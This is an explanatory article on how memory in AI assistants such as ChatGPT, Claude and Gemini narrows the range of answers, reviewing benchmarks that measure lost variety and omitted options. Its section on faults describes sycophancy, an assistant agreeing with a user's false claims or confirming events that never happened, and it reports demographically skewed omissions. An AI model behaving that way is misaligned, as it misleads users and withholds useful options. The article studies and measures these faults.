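# Over-personalisation in AI assistants: how memory narrows answers, and what serendipity, forgetting and diversity constraints can do about it

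## How an assistant remembers a user, and when personalisation becomes too much

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. The model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so users of early assistants had to repeat details such as a nut allergy or a half-finished thesis in every new chat.

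An assistant's memory is information from past conversations that it stores and adds to the context of later ones. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it writes an answer. With memory, two people can send the same words and get different answers, each fitted to the person. This becomes over-personalisation when the assistant uses information about a user more often, more strongly or more widely than the request calls for. One possible effect is narrowing, in which personalisation reduces the range of different useful answers that the user is likely to see.

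### From an old chat to a new answer

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March about a wonderful meal at an Italian restaurant, then asks in October what to cook for six guests on Saturday. Several things have to happen before the March conversation can affect the October answer.

The assistant first saves the conversation. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tests how memory affects the variety of answers, represents this history as a list of turns, $\mathcal{H} = ((u_1,a_1),\dots,(u_T,a_T))$, where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ is the reply.

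A writing process $W$, usually a language model, then condenses the history into a store, $\mathcal{M} = W(\mathcal{H})$. From the March chat it might produce the short note "The user loves Italian food". This note omits the restaurant and the occasion, and it treats one good meal as a lasting preference. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the content of such a log as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) explains that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course may lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays.

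Products differ in when they save information about a user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT at first saved notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. It now relies on a background process that reads many chats and keeps a summary of them up to date. Claude saves notes under separate topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

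When the October request $q$ arrives, the assistant must choose what to take from the store: $r = R(\mathcal{M}, q)$. Assistants commonly use a profile or retrieved memory. A profile is a standing summary of a user's traits and preferences that accompanies every request, whatever its subject. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, is a profile. Anthropic updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and the summary "provides context for every new standalone conversation". Retrieved memory consists of stored items that the system selects for one request because they resemble it, as in Claude's search through past chats. The usual method converts each note and the request into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the system takes the few notes whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

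Many products mix the two. ChatGPT keeps a summary and looks for further context only when that is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper on how Gemini uses personal data. Google therefore has to pick out and condense the relevant pieces, which it calls "context packing".

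The two arrangements tend to go wrong in different places. A profile gives the model the note about Italian food even when the user asks about a tax return. Retrieval would probably omit the note from the tax question, but it would almost certainly include it for the dinner, because the note and the question are both about food. That similarity doesn't reflect the fact that the guests will be eating too.

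In the last step the assistant joins the selected notes to the request, and the model writes its answer:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r)$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from". The model $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to many possible answers to $q$, so the same request may produce a tagine today and tacos tomorrow. Adding the note $r$ to the context makes lasagne and risotto more likely and the tagine less likely, although the user did not ask for Italian food. The model's parameters do not change. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same sequence in more general terms. One function fetches data about the user, another combines it with the request into a personalised prompt, and an ordinary model answers the prompt.

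Memory can also affect an answer before the model starts writing it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may add remembered details to a web search, such as a location or dietary preference when the user is looking for a restaurant, so the pages it finds are already selected partly on the basis of those details.

OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives an example of the setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats: a user who once said they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch.

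### How memory became the default

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and opened it to free and paying users that September. The larger change came on 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT started drawing on all of a subscriber's past conversations as well as saved notes; free users got a lighter version in June. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) records these steps in dated updates. In May 2026, ChatGPT's default model began to use more material from past chats, uploaded files and Gmail, if the user had connected it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI introduced the current background synthesis in June.

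Anthropic introduced memory later and started with businesses. Its September 2025 announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, presented memory as fully optional. Individual subscribers got it in October, and all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University's guide to the feature. By August 2026, memory was on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* states. Gemini's memory of past chats is also on by default, Android Central noted in *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Google's Personal Intelligence feature, launched in January 2026, links Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, but stays off until the user connects those services.

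The companies promote memory mainly as a way to save users from repeating themselves. In one OpenAI example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash control under water. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the diver has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names a flash trigger that suits the diver's camera and housing. OpenAI picked this example to show the feature at its best, but few people would prefer the checklist.

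Makers say less about overuse. OpenAI says good memory should carry useful context forward, follow preferences and constraints, and stay current over time. These criteria cover whether the assistant uses stored information correctly, but not whether a preference that is still true belongs in a particular answer. Anthropic tested its memory for over-accommodation, or being too ready to go along with the user, before extending it to individual subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

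Google is the most explicit of the three. Venkatachary lists "overpersonalization" first among known problems and calls it "tunnel vision", meaning that the model relies too heavily on a personal inference where it is not appropriate. A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them. Another, who has a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and gets suggestions only for running socks. Correcting Gemini does not always help, and a user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google gives no figures for how often these problems occur. In the Tom's Guide article *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, the reviewer found brainstorming "less boxed in" without the feature, though this is only one person's impression.

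### Four faults

The Australian itinerary and the socks show that over-personalisation covers several different things. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three of them.

Irrelevance means adding personal details to an answer that does not call for any. For example, an assistant asked how to clear a blocked drain might mention the user's pasta water. Hu and colleagues test for irrelevance with questions wholly outside a user's interests and with bait questions that only seem related to them. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test that spans chatbots and social media, gives a more embarrassing example, in which a hotel recommendation mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic facial surgery.

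Repetition means that the same preference shows up in answer after answer. For example, an assistant suggests an Italian dinner, then an Italian film for the evening, then Italy for the summer holiday. To measure repetition, Hu and colleagues ask several different questions related to one interest, compute the similarity of each pair of responses, and subtract the average from one. Jiang and colleagues call the same fault "fatigue".

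Excessive agreement, which researchers usually call sycophancy, means that the assistant puts the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. For example, a home cook insists that classic carbonara contains cream, and the assistant agrees. Hu and colleagues also count cases where the assistant confirms a past event that never came up, or always takes the user's side in a moral dispute. They ran their 1,700 questions on six language models with and without memory systems. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

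Neither team lists narrowing as a fault. The closest fault they list is repetition, where answers to different questions resemble each other, whereas narrowing reduces the range of answers that one question could receive. Narrowing can leave no visible trace. An answer that proposes lasagne, risotto and saltimbocca for Saturday is on topic and accurate. It need not mention the user's tastes, and it may be the first time the assistant has suggested Italian food to them. It would pass a check for each of the other faults, and the user cannot tell that the assistant might otherwise have suggested a tagine.

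To detect narrowing, a researcher has to give the model the same request many times, with and without memory, and compare how varied the answers are. Tan and colleagues did this and found that, on average, answers were less varied with every memory system they tried. They count two answers as different only if someone who had seen the first would still get some use from the second, so a reworded lasagne recipe doesn't count as a different answer.

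### The filter bubble and serendipity

The worry about personalisation predates AI assistants. It developed around recommender systems, the software that picks or ranks items such as videos, products or news for a user. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the American activist Eli Pariser argued that such personalisation would keep showing people more of what they already liked and hide the rest. The filter bubble is a hypothesis about how the information people see changes over time, so a single narrow answer does not establish it.

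Tan and colleagues apply the idea to assistants with an invented case. A user vents about immigration in one chat and later asks for local news. The assistant remembers the user's frustration and keeps suggesting negative stories about foreigners, passing over other local issues. The analogy with recommenders is reasonable but loose. A recommender usually shows a list the user can scroll through, while an assistant often writes one answer, which gives the user fewer alternatives. On the other hand, the user of an assistant can ask for something different.

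A bubble would deprive a user of serendipity, among other things. Serendipity is an encounter with something the user did not expect and finds valuable, and both conditions have to hold. A recipe picked at random would surprise the dinner host but probably be no help, and a tenth good pasta dish would help but be no surprise. Serendipity is therefore a stricter aim than variety, and harder to measure because it depends on how the person reacts.

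### When fewer options is what the user wants

When a vegetarian asks for a restaurant, an assistant that remembers their diet can leave out steakhouses, which makes the list shorter and better. OpenAI names this behaviour as a goal. A loss of variety is therefore not harmful in itself. Narrowing is wanted when the user would have rejected the missing answers for this request anyway, and unwanted when they would have been glad to see some of them. A count of different answers cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, because it falls in both.

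It helps to separate constraints from tastes. An allergy rules out some dishes, while a liking for Italian food makes some dishes more likely to please without making the others bad choices. Assistants get both kinds of information as short notes, and real requests mix them. In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the plan includes an afternoon in the Kampong Glam and Little India districts. With memory, ChatGPT builds the trip around wildlife photography, drops Kampong Glam, and lists Little India among the sights to skip if they would make the day too packed. It also meets the user's strict need for air conditioning. OpenAI presents the second plan as better, and it surely is on air conditioning, but the two plans don't show whether this traveller would have enjoyed Little India.

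The same preference can also be right for one request and wrong for the next. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the stored preference and the wording of the request stay the same, and only the circumstances change, such as who is coming along, who the purchase is for, or how much money is left. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. People find this easy, at least when the situations are this clear. Two annotators who judged 200 revised pairs reached 99.25% agreement on whether the preference applied.

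The eight language models that Lu and colleagues tested often applied a user's preference where it didn't fit. Each model was given the preference directly, along with 15 other memories, so failed retrieval could not be the cause. When the models wrote their own answers, both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, the model used the preference both times. These figures exclude answers that hedged by offering one option for each case, which might have been sensible for a vague request. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from four ready-made replies, but when writing freely it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

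The dinner for six is less clear-cut than the coffee. The host's love of Italian food is little evidence of what the guests like, but the host may well cook Italian food best, and a nervous cook might be grateful for the lasagne. Tan and colleagues met the same problem when they designed their test. They wrote requests on the same subject as a stored preference but in a different setting, so that nothing in the request would call for the preference. They concede that its relevance to a particular request "may still be open to debate", and argue that settling this would require knowing both the task and what the user intended.

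## How much memory narrows answers

Comparing answers with and without memory requires a rule for when two answers count as different and a number for how varied a set of answers is.

### Counting different answers

Tan and colleagues use the rule from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) that a second answer counts as different only if it is still useful to someone who has seen the first. A story retold with the same plot and new character names therefore counts as the same answer. Answers that count as the same belong to one class.

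If a model answers a request $k$ times and the answers fall into $m$ classes $C_1,\dots,C_m$, the simplest measure is the number of classes, $d_k = m$. This count gives an option that came up once the same weight as one that came up eight times. Class entropy also takes the shares into account. With $p_j = |C_j|/k$ as the share of answers in class $C_j$,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Entropy is zero bits when every answer belongs to the same class. With ten answers, its maximum is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, when each answer belongs to a different class.

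Suppose an assistant without memory answers the question about Saturday's dinner ten times. It suggests a tagine four times, tacos three times, lasagne twice and a roast chicken once:

$$H = 0.4(1.32) + 0.3(1.74) + 0.2(2.32) + 0.1(3.32) = 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

With the note about Italian food in its context, the assistant suggests lasagne eight times, risotto once and the tagine once. The number of different answers falls by a quarter, from four to three, while entropy halves to 0.92 bits. Entropy better reflects what a user would notice, because anyone who asks now has an 80% chance of getting lasagne.

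Language models give rather uniform answers even without memory, so memory reduces a range that is already small. The 20 models tested in *NoveltyBench* are now old, but many, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged fewer than three different answers in ten tries. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family.

### Questions with room for several answers

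Tan and colleagues built the 1,000 test cases of *MemBubble* around questions that relate to a stored preference but don't call for it. Unrelated questions would give memory no chance to affect the answer, and a narrow set of answers is good service when a question calls for the preference, so neither kind would make a good test.

They started with two public collections of real conversations with assistants, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept conversations of 10 to 100 messages and dropped those that were mainly translation, proofreading or role-play, because these reveal little about a person's lasting tastes. A language model then extracted preferences, each with a supporting quotation from the user, and a model from a different family checked that the quotation supported the preference.

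Two more models split each preference into an option, its category, and the situation in which the user expressed it. For a user who prefers to write functions for AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service, in Python, the option is Python, the category is programming languages, and the situation is cloud functions. One of the models, whose prompt left out the preferred option, then wrote a request for one member of the category in an unrelated situation. In this example, the request was to name a programming language to teach in an introductory high-school class, for which Python and several other languages are reasonable answers.

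In the last filtering step, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, answered each request five times without memory. A request stayed in the set only if the entropy of the five answers was above 1.4 bits, which means that no option came up more than twice. The results therefore apply to wide-open questions and do not measure how much memory narrows the answers to an ordinary day's mix of requests, many of which have one good answer.

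The histories are partly artificial too. Tan and colleagues placed each preference conversation at a random point among up to 50 others in the same language, with the added text limited to 30,000 tokens. The added conversations came from the same public collections but not from the same person, so although all the text is real, no actual user had this history. The preference also typically appears in only one conversation, whereas a real football fan would mention football repeatedly.

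Models made most of the decisions, so Tan and colleagues had two people check 200 candidates at each of three stages. Each person agreed with the models in 78.5% to 91.0% of cases, depending on the stage. The two people agreed with each other slightly more often at most stages.

### What each memory system did to variety

Six language models answered every request ten times in seven conditions: without memory, with the whole history, and with each of five memory systems. Developers can attach these five systems to a model; none is the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The systems differ in what they store and how much of it they retrieve. The table gives the average change from the no-memory condition across the six models.

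| What the model received with the request | Different answers | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | +1.8% | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS: passages from past chats, recent context and notes on the user | −16.5% | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG: the five most similar past chats, in their original wording | −17.1% | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank: three past exchanges or summaries of events | −28.6% | −39.6% |
| A-Mem: five notes with added descriptions and links to other notes | −28.7% | −39.9% |
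| mem0: ten short facts extracted from the chats | −33.9% | −46.7% |

Across the five memory systems, entropy fell by an average of 34.1% and the number of different answers by 25.0%. (The 34.7% in the paper's abstract is the fall in entropy compared with the whole history.) Entropy fell in all 30 combinations of model and memory system. With GPT-5.6-Luna, all ten answers belonged to one class for about 34% of requests with a memory system and about 6% without memory.

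The models that gave the most varied answers without memory generally lost the most variety with it. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol lost an average of 0.62 of its original 1.46 bits, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.18 of its 0.76. Under mem0, five of the six models ended up between 0.57 and 0.71 bits, and Llama 3.3 70B fell to 0.40. A user who switched to a more varied model would therefore keep little of the advantage with this kind of memory on.

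In one test case, which Tan and colleagues picked at random, a French music lover had once asked for help with a short text about the American guitarist Pat Metheny, whose music had opened new horizons for her. The test request was to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6-Luna named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times and three other musicians once each, an entropy of 1.36 bits. It named Metheny all ten times with four of the memory systems and nine times with MemoryOS. Besides narrowing the answers in this case, memory made them worse, because several had Metheny representing France, including one that noted he is American.

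The stored preference does seem to be what makes the answers more alike. Tan and colleagues measured the share of answers that contained a noun connected with the preference, and variety fell most in the combinations of model and memory where that share was highest. The measure relies on matching words, so it can miss an answer that follows the preference in other words.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, sorted the answers into classes. To check its sorting, two people independently sorted 100 sets of ten answers. The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between two groupings, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people scored 0.84 with each other, and the model scored 0.76 and 0.79 with them. This is good enough for averages over 1,000 requests, though any single request may have one class too many or too few. The model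 also did better than the original classifier of Zhang and colleagues, which matched human labels for 79% of pairs.

### The whole history and a selection from it

Giving a model the whole history caused almost no loss of variety on average, even though the history contained the same preference, so how memory is processed matters a great deal. A memory system selects a few items from dozens of conversations and often rewrites them. Somewhere in these steps, one remark about a guitarist becomes most of the information the model has about the user.

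NaiveRAG helps separate the effect of selecting memories from the effect of rewriting them, because it retrieves the past chats most similar to the request and leaves them unchanged. Entropy still fell by 22.8%, so selection alone is enough to cause a good part of the loss. The systems that store notes or facts mostly did worse, but they also retrieved different numbers of items, so their extra loss can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

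The average for the whole history also hides large differences between models. Entropy rose for Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3-flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and hardly changed for the two OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.33 bits, about a quarter of its entropy, which is as much as it lost with NaiveRAG and more than with MemoryOS. For this model, replacing a memory system with the raw history would not fix the narrowing.

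The whole history may also have done so little harm because it diluted the preference, which came up in only one of about 38 conversations on average. Tan and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated conversation for four of the memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna and 200 of the requests. Longer histories lessened the narrowing but did not remove it. With no unrelated conversations, the systems lowered the number of different answers out of ten by between 1.24 and 1.39. With 100, the drop was 0.93 for mem0, 0.67 for MemoryBank, 0.54 for A-Mem and 0.40 for MemoryOS. The paper does not report the same test for the whole history without a memory system, so it is unclear whether a short raw history also narrows answers.

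The small differences in this test deserve little weight. At 50 conversations, the setting used in the main experiment, A-Mem reduced the number of answers by 0.93 on the 200 requests but by 1.33 on all 1,000.

Retrieving more items did not consistently reduce the loss of answers. With NaiveRAG, the loss fell from 1.27 answers with one past chat to 0.88 with 20. With MemoryBank, it fell only from 1.15 to 1.00. With A-Mem and mem0, the loss grew as the number of items rose from one to ten, then shrank at 20, which left mem0 close to where it started (1.13 with one item and 1.16 with 20). One plausible explanation is that extra chats bring in other subjects, while extra short facts may restate the same preference, but the experiment does not test this.

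### Attempts to restore variety

A user might try to get around the narrowing by rephrasing the request. Tan and colleagues tried two such methods, both taken from Zhang and colleagues. In the first, a model rewrote each request in ten ways and the assistant answered each version once. This raised entropy in every condition, including the one without memory, so the gap between answers with and without memory remained. Rephrasing also changes what entropy measures here, since the ten answers no longer respond to the same request.

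The second method, an instruction to act as a producer of unique answers and give each user something new, had little effect by itself. The model writes each answer without the other nine in its input, so it has no information about which answer would be new. Combining both methods gave slightly more variety than rephrasing alone, but all five memory systems still produced less variety than the two conditions without a memory system.

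Temperature controls how far a model strays from its most probable next word. At low temperatures, nearly every condition gave the same few answers. Variety increased as the temperature rose to about 1.0, the value used in the main experiment. Between 1.0 and 2.0, the answers with memory gained little more variety. Tan and colleagues ran this test only on GLM-5.3-flash because other providers restrict the temperature setting.

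GPT-6-Sol's answers became slightly less varied as its reasoning effort increased, and the order of the memory conditions stayed the same. The gap also held when the researchers drew 5 or 20 answers to each request instead of 10, so the sample size does not explain it.

### Useful options left out

Entropy measures how spread out answers are, but not whether the missing ones were any good. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Their test, PRISK, covers irrelevant personal details and excessive agreement as well as narrowing. To test narrowing, it pairs 50 simulated users with 100 requests for advice, such as how to handle stress at work or earn extra income.

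For each request $q$, a language model collected the options from the answers to all the simulated users into one list, $V_q$, of about 20 options on average. Another model call marked which of them would be useful to a particular user $u$. This is the set $A(u,q)$. If $C$ is the set of options that an answer covers, then

$$\text{coverage rate} = \frac{|C|}{|V_q|}, \qquad \text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C \cap A(u,q)|}{|A(u,q)|}$$

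In one case with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full list had 39 options, of which 16 suited the user. With the user's profile in its context, the model covered 12 of the 39 (a coverage rate of 31%), including seven of the 16 that suited the user (a useful-item recall of 44%).

The profiles list ten things about a user, including age, gender, profession, income, health, mood and a stated preference. The retrieved memories are synthetic conversations on topics related to the request, but they contain nothing needed to answer it. Across 13 models, average recall was 81.3% with neither, 55.0% with retrieved memory, 43.5% with a profile and 39.6% with both. The abstract gives the overall loss as 41.7%, but this is the drop in percentage points, and recall fell by about half in relative terms.

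All 13 models lost more recall with the profile than with retrieved memory, though for some the difference was tiny. GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86.5% to 85.1% with retrieved memory and to 46.9% with a profile. The comparison slightly favours retrieval, because a routing step could leave out the retrieved memories when the request did not seem to need them, while the profile was always included.

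Some of the omissions varied with the user's age, gender or health. Wang and colleagues examined the request about extra income, which had 42 possible options. Users aged 22 or under got online surveys, small online tasks and virtual assistance, but not professional work. Women got suggestions such as selling crafts, and fewer of the better-paid careers. People in poor physical health were less likely to see consulting. These omissions are hard to defend as good personalisation. The instructions for judging usefulness list consulting as an example of work that remains reasonable for someone with a physical illness.

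However, this part of the evidence comes from one request. With 42 options and a significance threshold of 5%, up to two apparent differences per attribute would be likely by chance. The profiles also vary in many ways at once. A 20-year-old is often a student, for example, so the test cannot separate the effects of age and occupation. The paper describes its exclusion measure as causal, but that would require profiles that differ in only one attribute.

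### Forty points or five

Wang and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of profile and memory with a regression on 200 pairs of user and request, each in all four conditions:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 (P \times M) + u + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the score, here useful-item recall. $P$ and $M$ are 1 when the profile or the memory is present and 0 otherwise. $u$ accounts for some pairs being harder than others, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The estimates were $-0.055$ for the profile and $-0.025$ for memory. If recall runs from 0 to 1, these are losses of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In the main results, the same losses are 37.8 and 26.3 points.

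The choice of models cannot explain this, because even Qwen3-32B, which lost the least with a profile, lost 27 points in the main results. The interaction term cannot explain it either, because $\beta_1$ is by definition the effect of a profile when there is no memory.

A third set of figures suggests that Wang and colleagues did not calculate recall the same way throughout. To test whether the number of retrieved memories mattered, they measured recall again for three models with both profile and memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 62.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.4%, compared with 30.6% and 46.9% in the main results, which used the same number of memories.

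One possible cause is pooling. Twenty answers to a request will together cover far more options than any one of them, so a pooled baseline would make single personalised answers look very narrow. The paper's worked cases give some reason to suspect that the baseline was unstable. For one request, the paper reports 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 options without personalisation for five different users, although an answer that ignores the user should not vary between users. In those five cases, the average answer covered 54% of the useful options without a profile and 35% with one, a loss of about 18 points that matches neither of the other figures.

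Recall fell in every model and every personalised condition, and both regression estimates are statistically significant. The fall could be anywhere from a few points to about forty, so the larger figure should not be quoted alone. Tan and colleagues' finding that entropy fell by about a third is more reliable, because it comes from one procedure applied in the same way to every condition.

### The same preference in different answers

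Repetition is a related problem that appears over several requests, and *PersonaMem-v3* has two tests for it. Jiang and colleagues built *PersonaMem-v3* from real people's social media activity, pooled in groups of about ten people to protect their privacy, and had GPT-5.5 write the personal details and chats around that activity.

In the chatbot test, one user preference could shape the answers to a series of different questions. The assistant may use the preference a few times but then has to stop bringing it into every answer. Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 80.5 and 98.2 out of 100. In the recommender test, a language model ranks posts for a social media feed and, after a few repetitions, has to bring in new topics that still suit the user. The same combinations scored between 59.8 and 84.7, each lower than in the chatbot test. The two tasks are too different for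 a strict comparison, but the results suggest that it is easier for models to drop a subject in conversation than to replace it with a new one.

The chatbots' scores are fairly good, and they do not conflict with the loss of entropy because the test allows the first few uses of a preference. An assistant could recommend Pat Metheny for the diplomatic event every time and still pass, provided it stopped bringing him up later.

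The effect of memory varied by model. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3 on the chatbot test with the user's whole history, 90.3 with a summary it had written itself and 81.3 with mem0. Tan and colleagues' experiment found the same order, in which the whole history did no harm on average and mem0 did the most harm. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher with its own summary (98.2) than with the whole history (91.7).

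Jiang and colleagues found the same split in three tests of whether an assistant can leave out personal details that are irrelevant, sensitive or unwelcome. A summary lowered GPT-5.5's average score from 75.4 to 71.0 and raised Gemini's from 57.0 to 69.9. When the two models swapped summaries, both scored higher with GPT-5.5's. So the effect depends on both how well the summary is written and how the model uses it. Tan and colleagues used a single model to write all the memories, which keeps their comparison fair but excludes differences in how models write them.

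An assistant can also narrow its answers around something the user no longer wants. In a test of expired short-term interests, such as plans for a cruise, GPT-5.5 still relied on the old interest in 51.4% of cases when it used mem0 and 25.7% when it used its own summary.

### Whether users would miss the lost options

No user in these experiments asked for the missing options. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a language model used a list of ten attributes to decide what would be useful to a simulated person. Six human annotators checked 34 of these decisions and agreed with 84% of them on average, but individual rates ranged from 71% to 97%, so people evidently differ about what is useful to a stranger.

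The annotators also rated the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5. The average was 4.6 without personalisation and 4.3 with both profile and memory, whereas recall fell by half in the main results. The share of answers with the top rating fell more clearly, from 64% to 46%. Readers cannot easily notice that an option is missing, so high ratings do not prove that nothing was lost. But recall is a demanding standard because it counts every suitable option equally. Few people who ask for ways to earn extra money want all sixteen, and an answer that explains the four best in detail would score only 25%.

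The requests in *MemBubble* have the opposite limitation. Each asks for one suggestion, and the researchers compare ten parallel answers that no single user would see. How much a lack of variety among those answers affects a user depends on how many the user looks at. Zhang and colleagues account for this in a second measure. They assume that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p$, and they give no value to an answer that repeats an earlier one, so ten recommendations of Pat Metheny score no higher than one. When $p$ is zero, only the quality of the first answer counts, so variety doesn't affect the score. At their setting of 0.8, the user has a 64% chance of reaching a third answer.

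Real users can also ask for a different answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models gave more varied answers when asked for another one with the earlier answers still in the conversation. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested such a follow-up with memory on, so their results describe the first answer a user gets. A person who is satisfied with that answer, or who doesn't suspect memory shaped it, will not ask again.

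All these measures cover one user at a time. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compares the brands that models recommend to different buyers. The researchers placed a short description of the buyer, such as a company founder or a London business owner, before the same shopping request. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of brands, overlap was 0.42 to 0.51 between repeated runs for the same buyer and 0.22 to 0.35 between different buyers. The market leaders stayed in most lists, while the mid-sized brands changed. The researchers work for Unusual, a vendor in this field, and they put the description in the message instead of a memory. The study found differences in which brands appeared, but it does not establish that any buyer saw fewer brands.

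Personalisation can therefore narrow the range of answers each person gets while widening it across a population. Without memory, most people who asked GPT-5.6-Luna for a musician would have heard about Yo-Yo Ma, but with it each of them might hear about their own favourite.

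## Why memory narrows answers

Tan and colleagues measured how much memory reduces the variety of answers but left the cause for later work. Four steps could contribute. The assistant may store a remark as a broader preference than the user expressed, then retrieve it for a barely related request. The model may give that preference more weight than the request. Finally, the answer may be saved to memory and shape later answers.

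The evidence for these steps is uneven. The strongest comes from interventions, in which researchers change one step and see whether the answers change. A correlation between a step and bad answers is weaker evidence, because something else may cause both. For some steps, there is only a plausible argument.

### From one remark to a general preference

Hu and colleagues print the full memory that a model received with a question about budgeting. The notes come from LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations between pairs of speakers. In this test, Caroline is the user and her friend Melanie stands in for the assistant. In one conversation, Melanie says that she makes time for herself every day by running, reading or playing the violin. The memory system recorded this as a preference and inferred broader ones, including a preference for experiences that "create a sense of connection with the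 universe". It stored all of them in its memory of Caroline.

A more general note in memory seems relevant to more requests. "The user loves Italian food" seems relevant to any meal, and perhaps to films and holidays too, while "The user enjoyed a meal at an Italian restaurant in March" has little bearing on a dinner for six guests.

Extracting the right memories is hard. *AlpsBench* (2026), which tests memory on real conversations, reports that models that extract more memories are less precise and pick up more notes that are noisy or only weakly personal. *HaluMem* (2025) tests extraction, updating and answering separately, with more than 3,400 questions in each of two datasets, and reports that errors accumulate and grow from one stage to the next. But *HaluMem* counts only false or missing memories, not those that are true but too broad, as a note about Italian food can be.

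The idea that over-general notes narrow answers is therefore only a proposal so far. A direct test would give a model the same note with and without mention of its original occasion and compare the variety of the answers. The closest experiment, in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), sorted a user's memories by area of life instead of listing them all together, without changing the memories or the model. Across seven models, the best format reduced leakage, in which memories from one area affect answers in another, by 8.8% on average. This shows that the way an assistant presents its notes matters, but most of the leakage remained.

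### Simple and elaborate memory systems

If processing causes the harm, systems that process more should do worse, and *OP-Bench* offers some support for this. Hu and colleagues treated 20 LoCoMo speakers as users and had a language model write 10,000 candidate questions related to their lives. Automatic filtering left 4,289. Annotators then compared answers written with and without memory, and the researchers kept 1,700 questions. Of these, 882 test for repetition, 418 for irrelevance and 400 for excessive agreement.

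For $N$ answers with embeddings $\mathbf{e}_i$, the repetition score, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs, is

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le N} \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\binom{N}{2}$ is the number of pairs. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.3, or 30 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Higher scores mean less repetition. The table gives the range across the six models.

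| Memory system | Fall in overall score | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 62.4 to 71.9 |
| RAG: retrieves similar past text | 26.2% to 40.4% | 38.1 to 63.3 |
| mem0: extracts and merges facts | 42.9% to 56.4% | 46.9 to 57.6 |
| MemU: keeps organised files on the user | 49.0% to 57.6% | 46.3 to 56.5 |
| MemOS: manages structured memories across sessions | 49.6% to 61.1% | 40.0 to 54.7 |

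RAG, the simplest system, had the smallest overall fall with all six models. The pattern is less clear for repetition, the fault closest to narrowing. With Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, RAG gave the most repetitive answers of any system.

The size of these falls is little guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept a question only if annotators found the answer with memory worse than the one without. The overall scores also can't all be derived from the category scores with the same formula. The largest fall is given as 61.1%, but recalculating it gives about 51% if every question is weighted equally, or 54% if each of the three faults is.

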